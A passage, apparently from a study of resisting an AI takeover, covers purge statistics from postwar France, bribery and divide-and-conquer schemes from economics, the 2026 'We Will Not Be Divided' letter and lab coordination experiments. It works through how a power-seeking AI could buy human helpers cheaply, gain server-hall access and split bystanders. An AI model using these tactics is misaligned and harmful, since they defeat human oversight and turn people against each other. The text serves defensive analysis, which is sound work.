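France's provisional government took nearly the opposite approach to people who had served the Vichy regime, which collaborated with Nazi Germany. It declared that Vichy had never been legitimate, so obeying Vichy's orders was no excuse for senior officials. The historian Marc Bergère, in *L'épuration en France*, gives these figures for the legal purge:

| Outcome | Number |
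|---|---|
| Case files opened | 311,263 |
| Cases that the special courts decided | 127,751 |
| Acquittals and releases | 29,361 |
| Sentences of national degradation (loss of civic rights) | 95,000 |
| Sentences of prison or forced labour | 40,000 |
| Executions after a death sentence | about 1,500 |
| Summonses to committees that confiscated illicit profits | 123,000 |

Older accounts often give lower totals. Rousso (1992) warned in the article *L'épuration en France* that earlier sources seemed to have underestimated the scale of the legal purge.

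These figures show what collaborators faced after their side lost, but they do not show that the prospect of punishment deterred anyone. National degradation, one of the most common penalties, could not have deterred most of the conduct it punished, because the government created it only in August 1944, after that conduct had taken place. Treason already carried death or forced labour, which seemed excessive for minor collaboration, so the government made national degradation the penalty for a new offence, national unworthiness.

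The number of people in prison for collaboration also fell quickly. Bergère counts more than 40,000 at the start of 1945, 20,000 in 1947, 6,000 in 1950 and fewer than 1,000 in 1954. Parliament passed amnesty laws in 1951 and 1953. A future collaborator who knows this history might expect to serve only a few years of a long sentence, which would make the sentence less of a deterrent.

The courts convicted 3,184 defendants of national unworthiness but lifted the penalty because of their acts of resistance. A rule like this gives collaborators a reason to start helping the other side, even late in the war, but it may also reward opportunists who changed sides only when the result was clear.

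Resistance fighters and crowds killed roughly 9,000 to 10,000 suspected collaborators without a proper trial, several times as many as the courts executed. A pardon does little for a defector who expects a mob to kill them before they reach a court. A government that wanted to use an amnesty to draw people away from an AI would have to be able to protect those who accepted it.

### Whether helping an AI is a crime

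It is uncertain whether any country had, by October 2026, made it a specific offence to knowingly help an AI against human control. Many ways of helping one would be crimes anyway, under laws against hacking, theft, sabotage or terrorism. Krook's study of English law suggests that liability would often depend on what the person knew or intended.

Treason is a less certain basis for prosecution. The US Constitution limits it to waging war against the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". Courts have generally taken enemies to mean hostile foreign powers, and no court has decided whether an AI could be one. An armed attempt to overthrow the government on an AI's behalf might still count as waging war, though giving the AI a password might not.

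A legislature that wanted to deter defection would have to act before the offers arrived. It could set lighter penalties for minor help and state the terms on which people could come back, both of which France had to improvise. Many countries also forbid retroactive criminal laws, so a statute passed there after an attempted takeover could not punish the people who had already helped.

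## Recognising offers designed to split a group

So far, the AI in the running example has offered everyone the same terms. It could instead make a selective offer, paying only some members of a group in order to split it. Employers do this when they pay bonuses to strikers who return to work. Selective offers can cost far less than equal ones, and people who accept them can end up worse off than if everyone had refused.

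### Paying some people so that the rest follow

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a monopoly with 100 customers and a possible rival that needs at least 15 customers to be viable. If the monopoly signs 86 of them to contracts that forbid buying from anyone else, only 14 are left and the rival stays away. All the customers would like the rival to enter, but a customer who expects the others to sign expects no rival either way, and so signs because they lose nothing by it.

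The monopoly's plan depends on what customers expect of one another, and so does the AI's. In the running example, a person who expects all the others to defect gains 5.95 by joining them, and a person who expects nobody else to defect loses 4.04. An AI that is unsure which of these people expect can remove the doubt by paying some of them in advance, on top of the 10 it promises every helper if it wins. It ranks the 1,000 people, announces the payments, and relies on the following reasoning:

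1. The first person gets slightly more than 4.04, which makes up for the loss from defecting alone. Defecting only becomes more attractive as others do it, so this person accepts whatever the others do.
2. The second person can work out that the first will accept, and so needs only slightly more than 4.03.
3. Each person after that needs 0.01 less than the one before. By the 405th, at the tipping point, a token payment is enough.
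4. The remaining 595 gain by defecting once the first 405 have done so, and the AI pays them nothing in advance.

| Place in the ranking | Payment needed in advance |
|---|---|
| 1st | 4.04 |
| 100th | 3.05 |
| 200th | 2.05 |
| 300th | 1.05 |
| 404th | 0.01 |
| 406th to 1,000th | 0 |

The payments add up to about 818. An AI that had to offer everyone the same amount would need about 4,040, because each offer would have to be high enough to recruit the first person. Once all 1,000 have defected, each can expect 26 instead of 70, a combined loss of 44,000, or about 54 times what the AI paid in advance. Even the best-paid recruit can expect 30.04, including the payment.

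Li (2026), in *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider*, calls such payments strategic rents, because the party making the offers pays them only to overcome people's doubts about what others will do. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined what changes when that party cannot steer people towards the outcome it prefers, or must offer everyone the same contract. The effect depends on whether people become more or less eager to accept as others accept. In an assurance game they become more eager, so each recruit makes the next one cheaper. In the chicken version of the running example, each recruit makes the next one less willing, so early payments do not lead others to join.

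If people differ, the order of the offers matters too. Chan finds in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* that, in a large class of cases, the cheapest scheme ranks people by weight, roughly how strongly the group's choices affect each person's payoff, and works upwards from the lowest. An AI following this rule would first approach the people with the least at stake.

The scheme's weakness is that the 595 unpaid people have to know about the paid ones. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can work when everyone can see them. Such offers cannot arise in equilibrium when they are private and people hold passive beliefs, meaning that a surprising offer does not change what someone believes others were offered. This is a problem for an AI that recruits in secret, because it has to let later recruits know that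 it has already bought the earlier ones, and anyone it tells might go to the authorities.

### Paying only for the deciding vote

A briber can also make a very large promise that it will almost never have to keep. Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that an outsider can control a committee at no cost if it can pay decisive votes differently from other votes.

Suppose that a committee of 101 people is voting on whether to give an AI control of a power grid, and each member would lose 100 if the motion passed. The AI promises 101 to any member whose yes vote decides the result, and 0.01 to anyone else who votes yes. Each member then faces these payoffs:

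| Yes votes among the other 100 | Result of voting yes | Result of voting no |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | 0.01 | 0 |
| Exactly 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 or more | −99.99 | −100 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all 101 members vote yes. The motion would still have passed if any one of them had voted no, so nobody cast a deciding vote and nobody collects the payment of 101. The AI pays 1.01 in total, and the members lose 10,100.

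The same method would work in the threshold example from the section on what one defection changes, where the AI wins if at least 501 of 1,001 people defect. Leaving punishment aside, the AI could get everyone to defect for a total of 10.01. It would owe the large payment only if exactly 501 people defected, and it could then afford to pay because it would have won. So even an AI that is weak today can make the promise, although people still have to believe that it would pay.

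Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described a related trick in a 2015 blog post, *The P + epsilon Attack*. Some blockchain systems settle questions of fact by a vote and pay a reward, P, to everyone who votes with the majority. Suppose P is 10, and an attacker who wants a false answer to win promises 11 to anyone who votes for it if it loses. A vote for the false answer now earns 10 if that answer wins and 11 if it loses, while an honest vote earns at most 10. Everyone has reason to vote for the false answer, so it wins and the attacker pays nothing.

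Buterin's attacker has to pay when it loses, but a defeated AI would have nothing to pay with. An AI trying to seize power would have to leave the money beforehand with somebody who would still be there afterwards. Voters can also exploit a promise like this. If 51 of them vote honestly and the other 50 vote for the false answer, the true answer wins and the attacker owes 550. They would have to trust one another to stick to the plan, because if a single honest voter changed sides, the attacker would win and pay nothing.

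### Attacking one target at a time

An AI could also split a group by threatening its members one after another. In *First They Came for the Others*, Che, Huang and Lim (2026) ask why bystanders don't help the first victim when they might be next. The title comes from Martin Niemöller's lines about people who did not speak out when the Nazis came for the socialists, the trade unionists and the Jews.

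The model has one attacker and two possible victims. In one example that fits the model, a victim loses 1 if conquered and 0.3 from fighting. If both victims fight together, the attacker wins with probability 0.2, so each victim's expected loss is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A victim who fights alone is conquered with probability 0.8, so its expected loss is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is more than the 1 it would lose by surrendering. Fighting together is therefore the best response to an attacker who wants to conquer both.

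The second victim sees whether the first one fights before deciding whether to join in. If the second knew that it was also a target, it would join, and the first would fight because it expected help. So resistance fails because the second victim doesn't know whether it is a target, not because neither dares to go first.

Only the attacker knows how much it would gain from conquering each victim. In the simplest case, the gains are two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and everybody knows which victim is worth more to the attacker and so would be attacked first. The attacker loses c each time it attacks. If the first victim is going to surrender, the attacker strikes whenever its gain from that victim is more than c, and then attacks the bystander if its gain from the bystander is also more than c. After the first attack, the bystander can work out that its chance of being next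 is (1 − c)/(1 + c).

Joining the fight costs the bystander 0.5 on average, and staying out costs 1 if it turns out to be next. It therefore joins if its chance of being next is above one half, which is the case when c is below one third:

| Cost of each attack (c) | Bystander's chance of being next if the first victim surrenders | What the bystander does | Chance that the attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
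| 0.10 | 82% | Joins | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% | Joins | 0% |
| 0.34 | 49% | Stays out | 88% |
| 0.50 | 33% | Stays out | 75% |

Raising the cost of an attack discourages attacks at first. At a cost of 0.25, no attacker could profit from fighting both victims at once. But when the cost passes one third, the chance of an attack jumps from zero to almost 90 percent. The bystander reasons that anyone who attacked the first victim at such a high cost must have had a special reason, so the attack probably has nothing to do with anyone else. The first victim expects no help and surrenders. The bystander's own chance of being attacked also rises, from zero to about 44 percent.

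Above one third, joint resistance is still possible if both victims expect it. The table is based on the assumption that the attacker gets its preferred outcome whenever that outcome is possible. Che and colleagues also study a case where the response is uncertain, and attacks jump there as well. Their historical examples illustrate the model but do not test it. One is the Munich Agreement of 1938, when Hitler presented his claim to the Sudetenland, part of Czechoslovakia, as a limited grievance about ethnic Germans. Another is Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader, who used the phrase "salami tactics" for removing his opponents slice by slice.

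The model suggests that bystanders could misread a shocking first move by an AI. If an AI that had always seemed cooperative seized one company's data centres, other companies might look for something that company had done to provoke it. They would be more likely to see the attack as exceptional because it was so unlike anything the AI had done before. Bystanders could also become complacent if they have other allies. In a version of the model with three victims, the second is less willing to defend the first if it can count on the third for help later.

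### Letting helpers undercut one another

People who help an AI in the hope of a reward may get less than their help is worth. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models bargaining between humans and AI in general, but doesn't discuss traitors in particular. In his model, if an AI needs something that it can get from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had if bargaining had failed, because the groups compete to supply the AI by accepting less.

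The AI could get into the server hall for a much smaller payment if any of the five technicians can open it than if only one can. Suppose access is worth 500 to the AI, giving it access would lower each technician's own prospects by 4, and the risk of punishment is equivalent to a loss of 3 for whoever opens the door. If only one technician could open it, that technician would want at least 7 and could hold out for much more. But if each of the five expects one of the others to open it, each expects to lose the 4 anyway and would open it for slightly more than 3. The AI then pays about 3 for access worth 500 to it, and the five technicians lose 20 between them.

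Here the belief that somebody else will do it weakens the helpers' scruples and also reduces their payment. A smaller reward also means that the AI must be more likely to win for defecting to be worthwhile.

Suppliers who jointly control something can escape the competition, since the AI cannot play them off against each other. Mohseni warns that such control protects only the people who have it. In one of his computed examples, a small group controls what the AI depends on. Although the AI cares nothing for them, they stay better off than before AI until it hardly needs humans. To stay better off, everyone else needs the AI to care about humans much earlier. An AI could therefore treat such a group well for a long time, and this need not be a sign of how it would treat everyone else.

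### What happened in the laboratory

Nobody has tested these methods on people choosing whether to help an AI, but economists have run experiments with similar incentives. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) recreated the market with the monopoly and the possible rival. They varied whether the seller could offer buyers different terms and whether the buyers could talk to each other before deciding.

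When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, buyers who could talk to each other were less likely to shut out the rival and received more generous offers, even though their messages weren't binding. The working-paper version of *Naked Exclusion* compares this situation to a stag hunt. Talking protected buyers much less when the seller could treat them differently. Sellers responded with divide-and-conquer offers, and buyers who could talk were more likely to shut out the rival than when the seller had to treat them equally.

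This result suggests that telling people that others are loyal may work well for organising resistance to an AI when its offer is open to everyone. It may not be enough when the offers are unequal, because someone offered a large enough payment gains by accepting even if everyone else keeps their word.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast analysed a ruler who splits a population by favouring part of it. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose two groups each have 8 units and the ruler can take 6 from either. A group that resists loses 1 unit, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If the ruler tries to take from both, they face an assurance game, in which resisting together leaves each with 7 and giving in leaves each with 2.

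Now suppose the ruler takes 6 from one group and gives 2 of it to the other. The favoured group has 10 if it does nothing and 7 if it helps to resist, so it does nothing and the victims are left with 2. If this happens only once, the favoured group has no selfish reason to act differently. If the ruler picks a new victim each time, each group averages 6 if they abandon each other, 7 if they always resist together, and 8 if the prospect of joint resistance deters the ruler. Each group can then make its help conditional on the other's.

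Weingast thought that groups often fail to act together against a ruler because they disagree about which of the ruler's acts are abuses. A constitution or pact can help by stating the limits in advance, so that everybody recognises when to act.

Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui tested a game based on this model in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (2007). One participant played a leader, who could take from two responders, one of them or neither. The responders then decided separately whether to resist, and resistance succeeded only if both did. The game was played once, so a purely selfish responder whom the leader had spared would not help the other.

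Without communication, leaders left both responders alone only 7 percent of the time. When responders could message each other about whether they intended to resist, this rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether they communicated before or after the leader acted. The messages were not binding, so selfishness alone cannot explain the improvement. Most leaders still took from somebody. Responders also wrote different messages if the leader could read them, and leaders used what they read to choose their victims. If an AI could read its opponents' messages, their attempts to organise might show it whom to approach.

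### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, employees of two AI companies accused the US government of using a divide-and-conquer strategy. Their reasoning was close to the theory, although the dispute concerned pressure from a government rather than a decision about whether to help an AI. The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic's AI models to be available for "all lawful use". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

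On 26 February, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter of support titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get their companies to accept what Anthropic had refused, by making each afraid that the other would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes them as adding, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The letter was meant to show staff where the others stood, and according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories hoped to create "shared understanding and solidarity".

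Axios counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the first evening. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later put the total at over 450, about half of them anonymous. The organisers, who did not work for either company, checked that signers were current employees. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the total had reached nearly 900 by 10 March. That was still well under 1 percent of the two companies' combined staff.

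The companies did not hold out together for long. On 27 February, the day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. That day he announced an agreement with the Pentagon, hours after Anthropic's negotiations had collapsed. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

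Whether OpenAI gave in is disputed. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its contract allows the Pentagon to use its system "for all lawful purposes". But OpenAI also says it runs its own safeguards and can check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, and on 2 March it announced additional wording against domestic surveillance. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of these limits.

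Google signed an AI deal with the Pentagon in April, on the day that more than 600 of its employees asked it to refuse classified work. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. On 1 May, the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

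The letter's argument holds in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company is still tempted to accept even if it knows its rivals will refuse. A rival's refusal may even make the contract more valuable. OpenAI knew Anthropic's position when it signed its contract. That fits the prisoner's dilemma better, though it also fits OpenAI's account that it obtained the limits Anthropic wanted. The letter was also a weak test of solidarity, because its signatories could not commit their employers to anything.

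More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind later supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court brief. They argued that blacklisting one company threatened the whole American AI industry. In the terms of Che and colleagues, they were urging bystanders to see the attack on Anthropic as the start of something larger rather than a private quarrel.

### Signs of a divisive offer, and replies

An AI may have honest reasons to pay people differently, since a key-holder's help is worth more than an ordinary person's. Unequal pay is more suspicious when people's help is equally useful and their pay depends on how early they accept. In the running example, every defector adds the same 0.0005, so the AI's only reason to pay the first person 4.04 and the 500th nothing is to start a cascade. In practice, this would look like a bonus for the first to sign or a payment that falls every day.

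People who receive such an offer can compare it with what others have received, which gives the AI a good reason to demand secrecy. A government can also raise the amount the AI has to pay early recruits. Doubling the punishment to 20 raises the total the AI has to pay in advance from 818 to about 4,065. Paying 5 to everyone who reports an approach raises it to about 4,090, though the authorities would need evidence to keep people from inventing approaches. Announcing how many people have accepted could help the AI, because the unpaid majority joins only when it believes that enough others have, so it is safer to announce refusals.

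A very large reward that depends on an unlikely event is a sign of the deciding-vote trick. Anyone who receives such an offer should ask what it pays in the most likely case, which for the committee members was 0.01. A committee can protect itself with a secret ballot. If the AI cannot see who voted yes, a member can vote no and claim the money anyway, so the promise gives members no reason to vote yes. Secrecy does not help when the AI can see the act directly, such as someone handing over a password.

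When an AI attacks or threatens somebody, reassurance to everyone else is a warning sign. The AI might say that the victim was a special case, or that it will remember who stayed neutral. Che and colleagues call the belief that neutrality alone brings safety "magical thinking", because staying out does not reduce what the attacker would gain from attacking the bystander. They mention the Netherlands, which had stayed out of the First World War and remained neutral until Germany invaded in 1940.

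Even a real guarantee can be harmful. In the model above, with an attack cost of 0.3, the bystander would join the fight and nobody would attack. Now the attacker and the bystander sign a non-aggression pact, and either side loses 0.1 if it breaks the pact. The bystander's chance of being next falls to about 40 percent, and joining the fight would mean breaking the pact, so it stays out. The chance of an attack on the first victim rises from zero to 91 percent. Despite the pact, the bystander's own chance of being attacked rises from zero to 36 percent.

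A mutual-defence pact between the victims has the opposite effect, even with a small penalty for refusing to help. At an attack cost of 0.4, the bystander could normally stay out, since its chance of being next is only 43 percent. A penalty slightly above 0.07 would make it join, and no attack would then be profitable. Companies or governments could agree in advance which acts by an AI, such as seizing any member's servers, would oblige all of them to respond, so that they would not have to decide during a crisis whether the first victim was a special case.

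An AI that tells people how many others would do the job for less is trying to get them to undercut one another. It may be bluffing, and they could check with their colleagues before believing it. Changing the job so that no one can do it alone is more reliable. If a server hall opens only when all five technicians turn their keys, the AI cannot use one technician's willingness to lower another's price.

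## Checking the theory against experiments on cooperation

The running example assumes that people compare expected values and choose the option with the larger one. Economists have tested that assumption by having volunteers play small games for money. None of the volunteers had to decide whether to help an AI, but many, like a loyalist, would benefit from cooperating only if enough others cooperated.

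### Large groups and weak links

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published one of the best-known of these experiments in 1990. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes how students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. A player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times the player's own effort. Leaving out the choices in between, the payoffs looked like this:

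| | Everyone else chooses 7 | Someone else chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 7 | $1.30 | $0.10 |
| Choose 1 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

This is an assurance game in which one player's low effort wastes everyone else's. In groups of 14 to 16, first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 percent of players had dropped to the lowest effort. The players understood the game, because when the researchers made effort free, 84 percent immediately chose 7, the highest effort, and 96 percent were choosing it by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84 percent were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds.

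Players in small groups, nearly all of them pairs, behaved differently. When the same two people stayed together, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When players got a new partner each round, their choices showed no clear trend.

The payoffs help explain the difference. A player choosing between 7 and 1 should pick 7 only if there is at least an even chance that nobody else picks 1. With one partner, this means the partner must be at least 50 percent likely to avoid 1. With 14 others, each must be about 95 percent likely to avoid it, so a player who mostly trusts everyone else can still have good reason to pick 1.

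The five technicians are in this position if any one of them can open the server hall alone. The experiment suggests that it would help to give fewer people that access and to keep the same people working together.

The running example is much less fragile. Loyalty remains the better choice until about 40 percent of the others defect, and with that much tolerance a large group is safer than a small one. If each person independently defects with probability 0.35, the chance that at least four of the other nine defect in a group of ten is about 39 percent, while the chance that more than 404 of the other 999 defect in a group of 1,000 is less than one in a thousand. A rumour that reached everybody at once would remove this advantage, because people would no longer be deciding independently.

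Van Huyck and his colleagues also ran games, usually with nine players, in which pay depended on the group's median choice. A higher median paid everyone more, and players lost money by straying from it. With three minor exceptions, every group settled within five or ten rounds on the median it had happened to choose at the start. If the outcome of a struggle with an AI depended on what most people did, the first reports of what others were choosing could have a lasting effect.

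### How much doubt loyalty can survive

Under the assumptions of global games, all 1,000 people pick the risk-dominant option, so they all defect at a punishment of 10 and all stay loyal at 12.2. Laboratory stag hunts partly support this prediction.

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 players and added their own. They described each game by the highest chance of the partner hunting hare at which hunting stag is still the better choice. Stag is risk-dominant if this figure is above 50 percent. In the running example, the equivalent figure for loyalty is about 40 percent, and raising the punishment to 20 would increase it to about 74 percent.

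In their main new experiment, students at Brown University played 16 different two-person stag hunts in each of 15 rounds and met a new partner every round. Two stag hunters earned 90 points each and two hare hunters earned 60 each. The researchers varied what players got when their choices differed, and they paid $35 per 100 points for one game picked at random. Six of the 16 games show the pattern:

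| Doubt that stag can survive | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 40% | 9% |
| 38% | 47% | 20% |
| 47% | 43% | 19% |
| 57% | 63% | 57% |
| 60% | 74% | 80% |
| 76% | 84% | 97% |

Inexperienced players responded only slightly to the payoffs. With practice, they avoided stag when it was fragile and chose it when it was robust. Based on these figures, doubling the punishment in the running example could move a population from mostly defecting to mostly staying loyal.

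But the payoffs alone did not determine what players chose. In the game where stag was the better choice at up to 57 percent doubt, more than 90 percent of players in one session ended up choosing stag, while in another session fewer than 20 percent did. The game with a limit of 38 percent is the closest in the table to the running example. In separate sessions where players saw only that game, the share choosing stag rose with experience to a high level. Making the single game more complicated did not remove the difference from the 16-game sessions, so players there probably weren't just overwhelmed by the number of games. In some of the earlier experiments, too, whole sessions settled on stag when it was not risk-dominant.

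Risk dominance is a reasonable guide to which offers are dangerous, but it does not show that 1,000 people facing a punishment of 10 are bound to defect. Dal Bó and his colleagues also found that players behaved much the same when paid in a way that should make them neutral about risk, so their choices reflected doubt about one another rather than a general dislike of gambling.

Some people seem to tolerate this doubt better than others. In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found that people who choose stag in a simple stag hunt game are significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. Organisers of resistance might therefore do well to start with people who have taken a chance on others before.

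### What talking achieves

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, studied a stag hunt in which, compared with hunting hare, a player who hunted stag alone lost four times what each player gained if both hunted it. Stag was therefore worthwhile only if the partner was at least 80 percent likely to choose it too. Thirty people played 22 rounds without communicating, and they overwhelmingly chose hare.

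When both players could send a message before choosing, they always reached the better outcome. When only one could, they sometimes failed to. This may be because a one-way message reassures the listener but leaves the speaker unsure what the listener will do. If this carries over, a government broadcast urging people to stay loyal should work less well than meetings in which people hear from one another.

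These players had no reason to lie, because someone who hunted hare earned the same whatever their partner did. In the running example, people who plan to defect do have a reason to claim they are loyal, so messages may deserve less trust there.

Talking helps less reliably in other games. When Cooper and his colleagues used games with an additional cooperative strategy, one-way messages led to more efficient play, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures. In the experiments with a divider, talking protected buyers much less once the seller could offer them different terms. Talking seems to work best when nobody has a private reason to abandon the group.

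### Matchers and free riders

Without punishment, everyone in the running example has a private reason to defect. The nearest laboratory equivalent is the public goods game, in which each player earns most by keeping their money but the group earns most if everyone contributes.

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to a player who kept it. A token put into the common project was worth 0.4 to each of the four players, so contributing it cost the player 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. The students earned about $21 on average.

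Besides choosing an ordinary contribution, every student filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. The researchers then picked one member of each group at random and used that student's table to set the real contribution. Since nobody would play again, the students had no reputation to build. The tables fell into these types:

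| Type | Students | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 (50%) | Gave more when others gave more |
| Free riders | 13 (30%) | Gave nothing, whatever others gave |
| Hump-shaped contributors | 6 (14%) | Matched others up to about half, then gave less and less |
| Others | 3 (7%) | Gave one token every time, or showed no clear pattern |

Conditional cooperators contribute if others do and stop if they do not. Only four of the 22 matched the others' contributions exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less.

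These habits explain why contributions usually shrink when a group plays repeatedly. Suppose a group has one free rider and three people who exactly match the average of the others. If the three start by giving 10 tokens each, each sees an average of 6.7 from the other members and gives that in the next round. They then give 4.4, and then 3. Although the three are willing to cooperate throughout, the free rider brings their contributions close to zero within a few rounds. Real matchers, who give a little less than the average, would get there sooner. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) confirmed that contributions decline because many people want to give less than others.

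Forty-four students is a small sample, but later studies broadly support the result. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications, with more than 7,000 observations in total. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and people who gave substantial amounts regardless of others were very rare. A 2009 Russian study found a similar share of conditional cooperators but different proportions of the other types, and FORRT's register of replications lists it as a mixed result under *Are people conditionally cooperative?*

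If the 1,000 people behaved like the Zurich students and there were no punishment, about 300 would defect whatever the others did. The AI's chance of winning would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, and each loyalist's prospects would fall from 70 to 55. The 500 or so matchers might then follow either the loyal majority or the 300 defectors. If they followed the defectors, the AI's chance would reach 0.70. Anyone organising resistance could count on few people to refuse regardless of what others did.

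A punishment of 10 would keep the free riders loyal too, as long as few enough others defected. It would also help keep the matchers loyal, because they would not see 300 people defect unpunished.

But keeping 20 tokens is a much smaller wrong than helping an AI seize power. Many of the 13 free riders would presumably turn down a bribe of the same size to betray people they knew, while a huge reward might tempt some of the conditional cooperators. The Zurich percentages show that these types exist, but they aren't enough to predict how many people would defect.

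Matchers' goals matter too. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) repeated the Zurich method with different financial incentives and classed a quarter of participants as "strong" conditional cooperators, who matched others' contributions only when doing so made the group better off overall. An AI would have a good chance of winning them over by persuading them that refusing is useless. They could also be the most receptive to evidence that each defection harms others.

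### Reaching a target together

Some goods exist only if a group contributes enough. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether a group will reach a target when every member suffers if it fails. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later repeated part of the experiment, gives the rules. Six players started with €40 each and had ten rounds to contribute €120 in total. Each gave €0, €2 or €4 per round. If they reached the target, the researchers spent the €120 on a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players kept the rest of their money. If they fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the version.

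If everyone pays the fair share of €20, each player is certain to keep €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Reaching the target is therefore clearly worthwhile at 90 percent, but only about half the groups did so.

According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by a small margin. Players who contributed to these groups could expect to keep less than if they had given nothing. At the highest risk, a player who gave €18 could expect to keep €2.20, compared with €4 for a player who gave nothing.

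Players in these groups saw what each of the others had given in the previous round, but this was not enough to save the groups. Conditional cooperators could also see who was holding back. Visibility seems to help more when people can respond by changing whom they deal with. In the stag hunt experiment *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* (2021), players could choose their neighbours. Those who cooperated excluded those who did not, and the excluded players changed their behaviour and got back in. Players carried out only a few exclusions, so most of the effect came from the threat. Loyalists could likewise refuse to share access or information with colleagues who would not commit themselves, but secret defectors would commit themselves too.

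Messages can also help a group keep cooperating. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players of a similar game could tell one another how they felt and how they thought things would turn out. Groups did better with these messages, even when their members came from different cultures. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, when matchers would otherwise give up, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

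### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The clearest warning for anyone organising resistance to an AI comes from *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid all ten members €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the members proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

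In half the groups, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the other half, it could be any number from 100 to 200 with equal probability, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it after they had bought their chips. The researchers also varied whether players knew the exact size of the loss:

| What players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average total pledged | Average total bought |
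|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but every group failed when the threshold was uncertain. When players knew the threshold, 98 percent of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and two groups failed, each because one person broke a pledge. When players did not know the threshold, they pledged slightly more, but at least three quarters of them bought less than they had pledged.

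This follows from the payoffs. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine members have bought 135 chips, the last member can either buy the remaining 15 for €6 or lose €15, so keeping the promise is the better choice. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip above 100 lowers the chance of a loss by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Buying it therefore benefits the group but loses the buyer money, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

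A little uncertainty need not have this effect. The theory predicts a sharp dividing line, where cooperation succeeds if the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fails if it is wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and their results strongly supported it. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, the line would fall at a range of about 16 chips. In a narrower range, each extra chip lowers the risk by enough to be worth €1 to the person who buys it.

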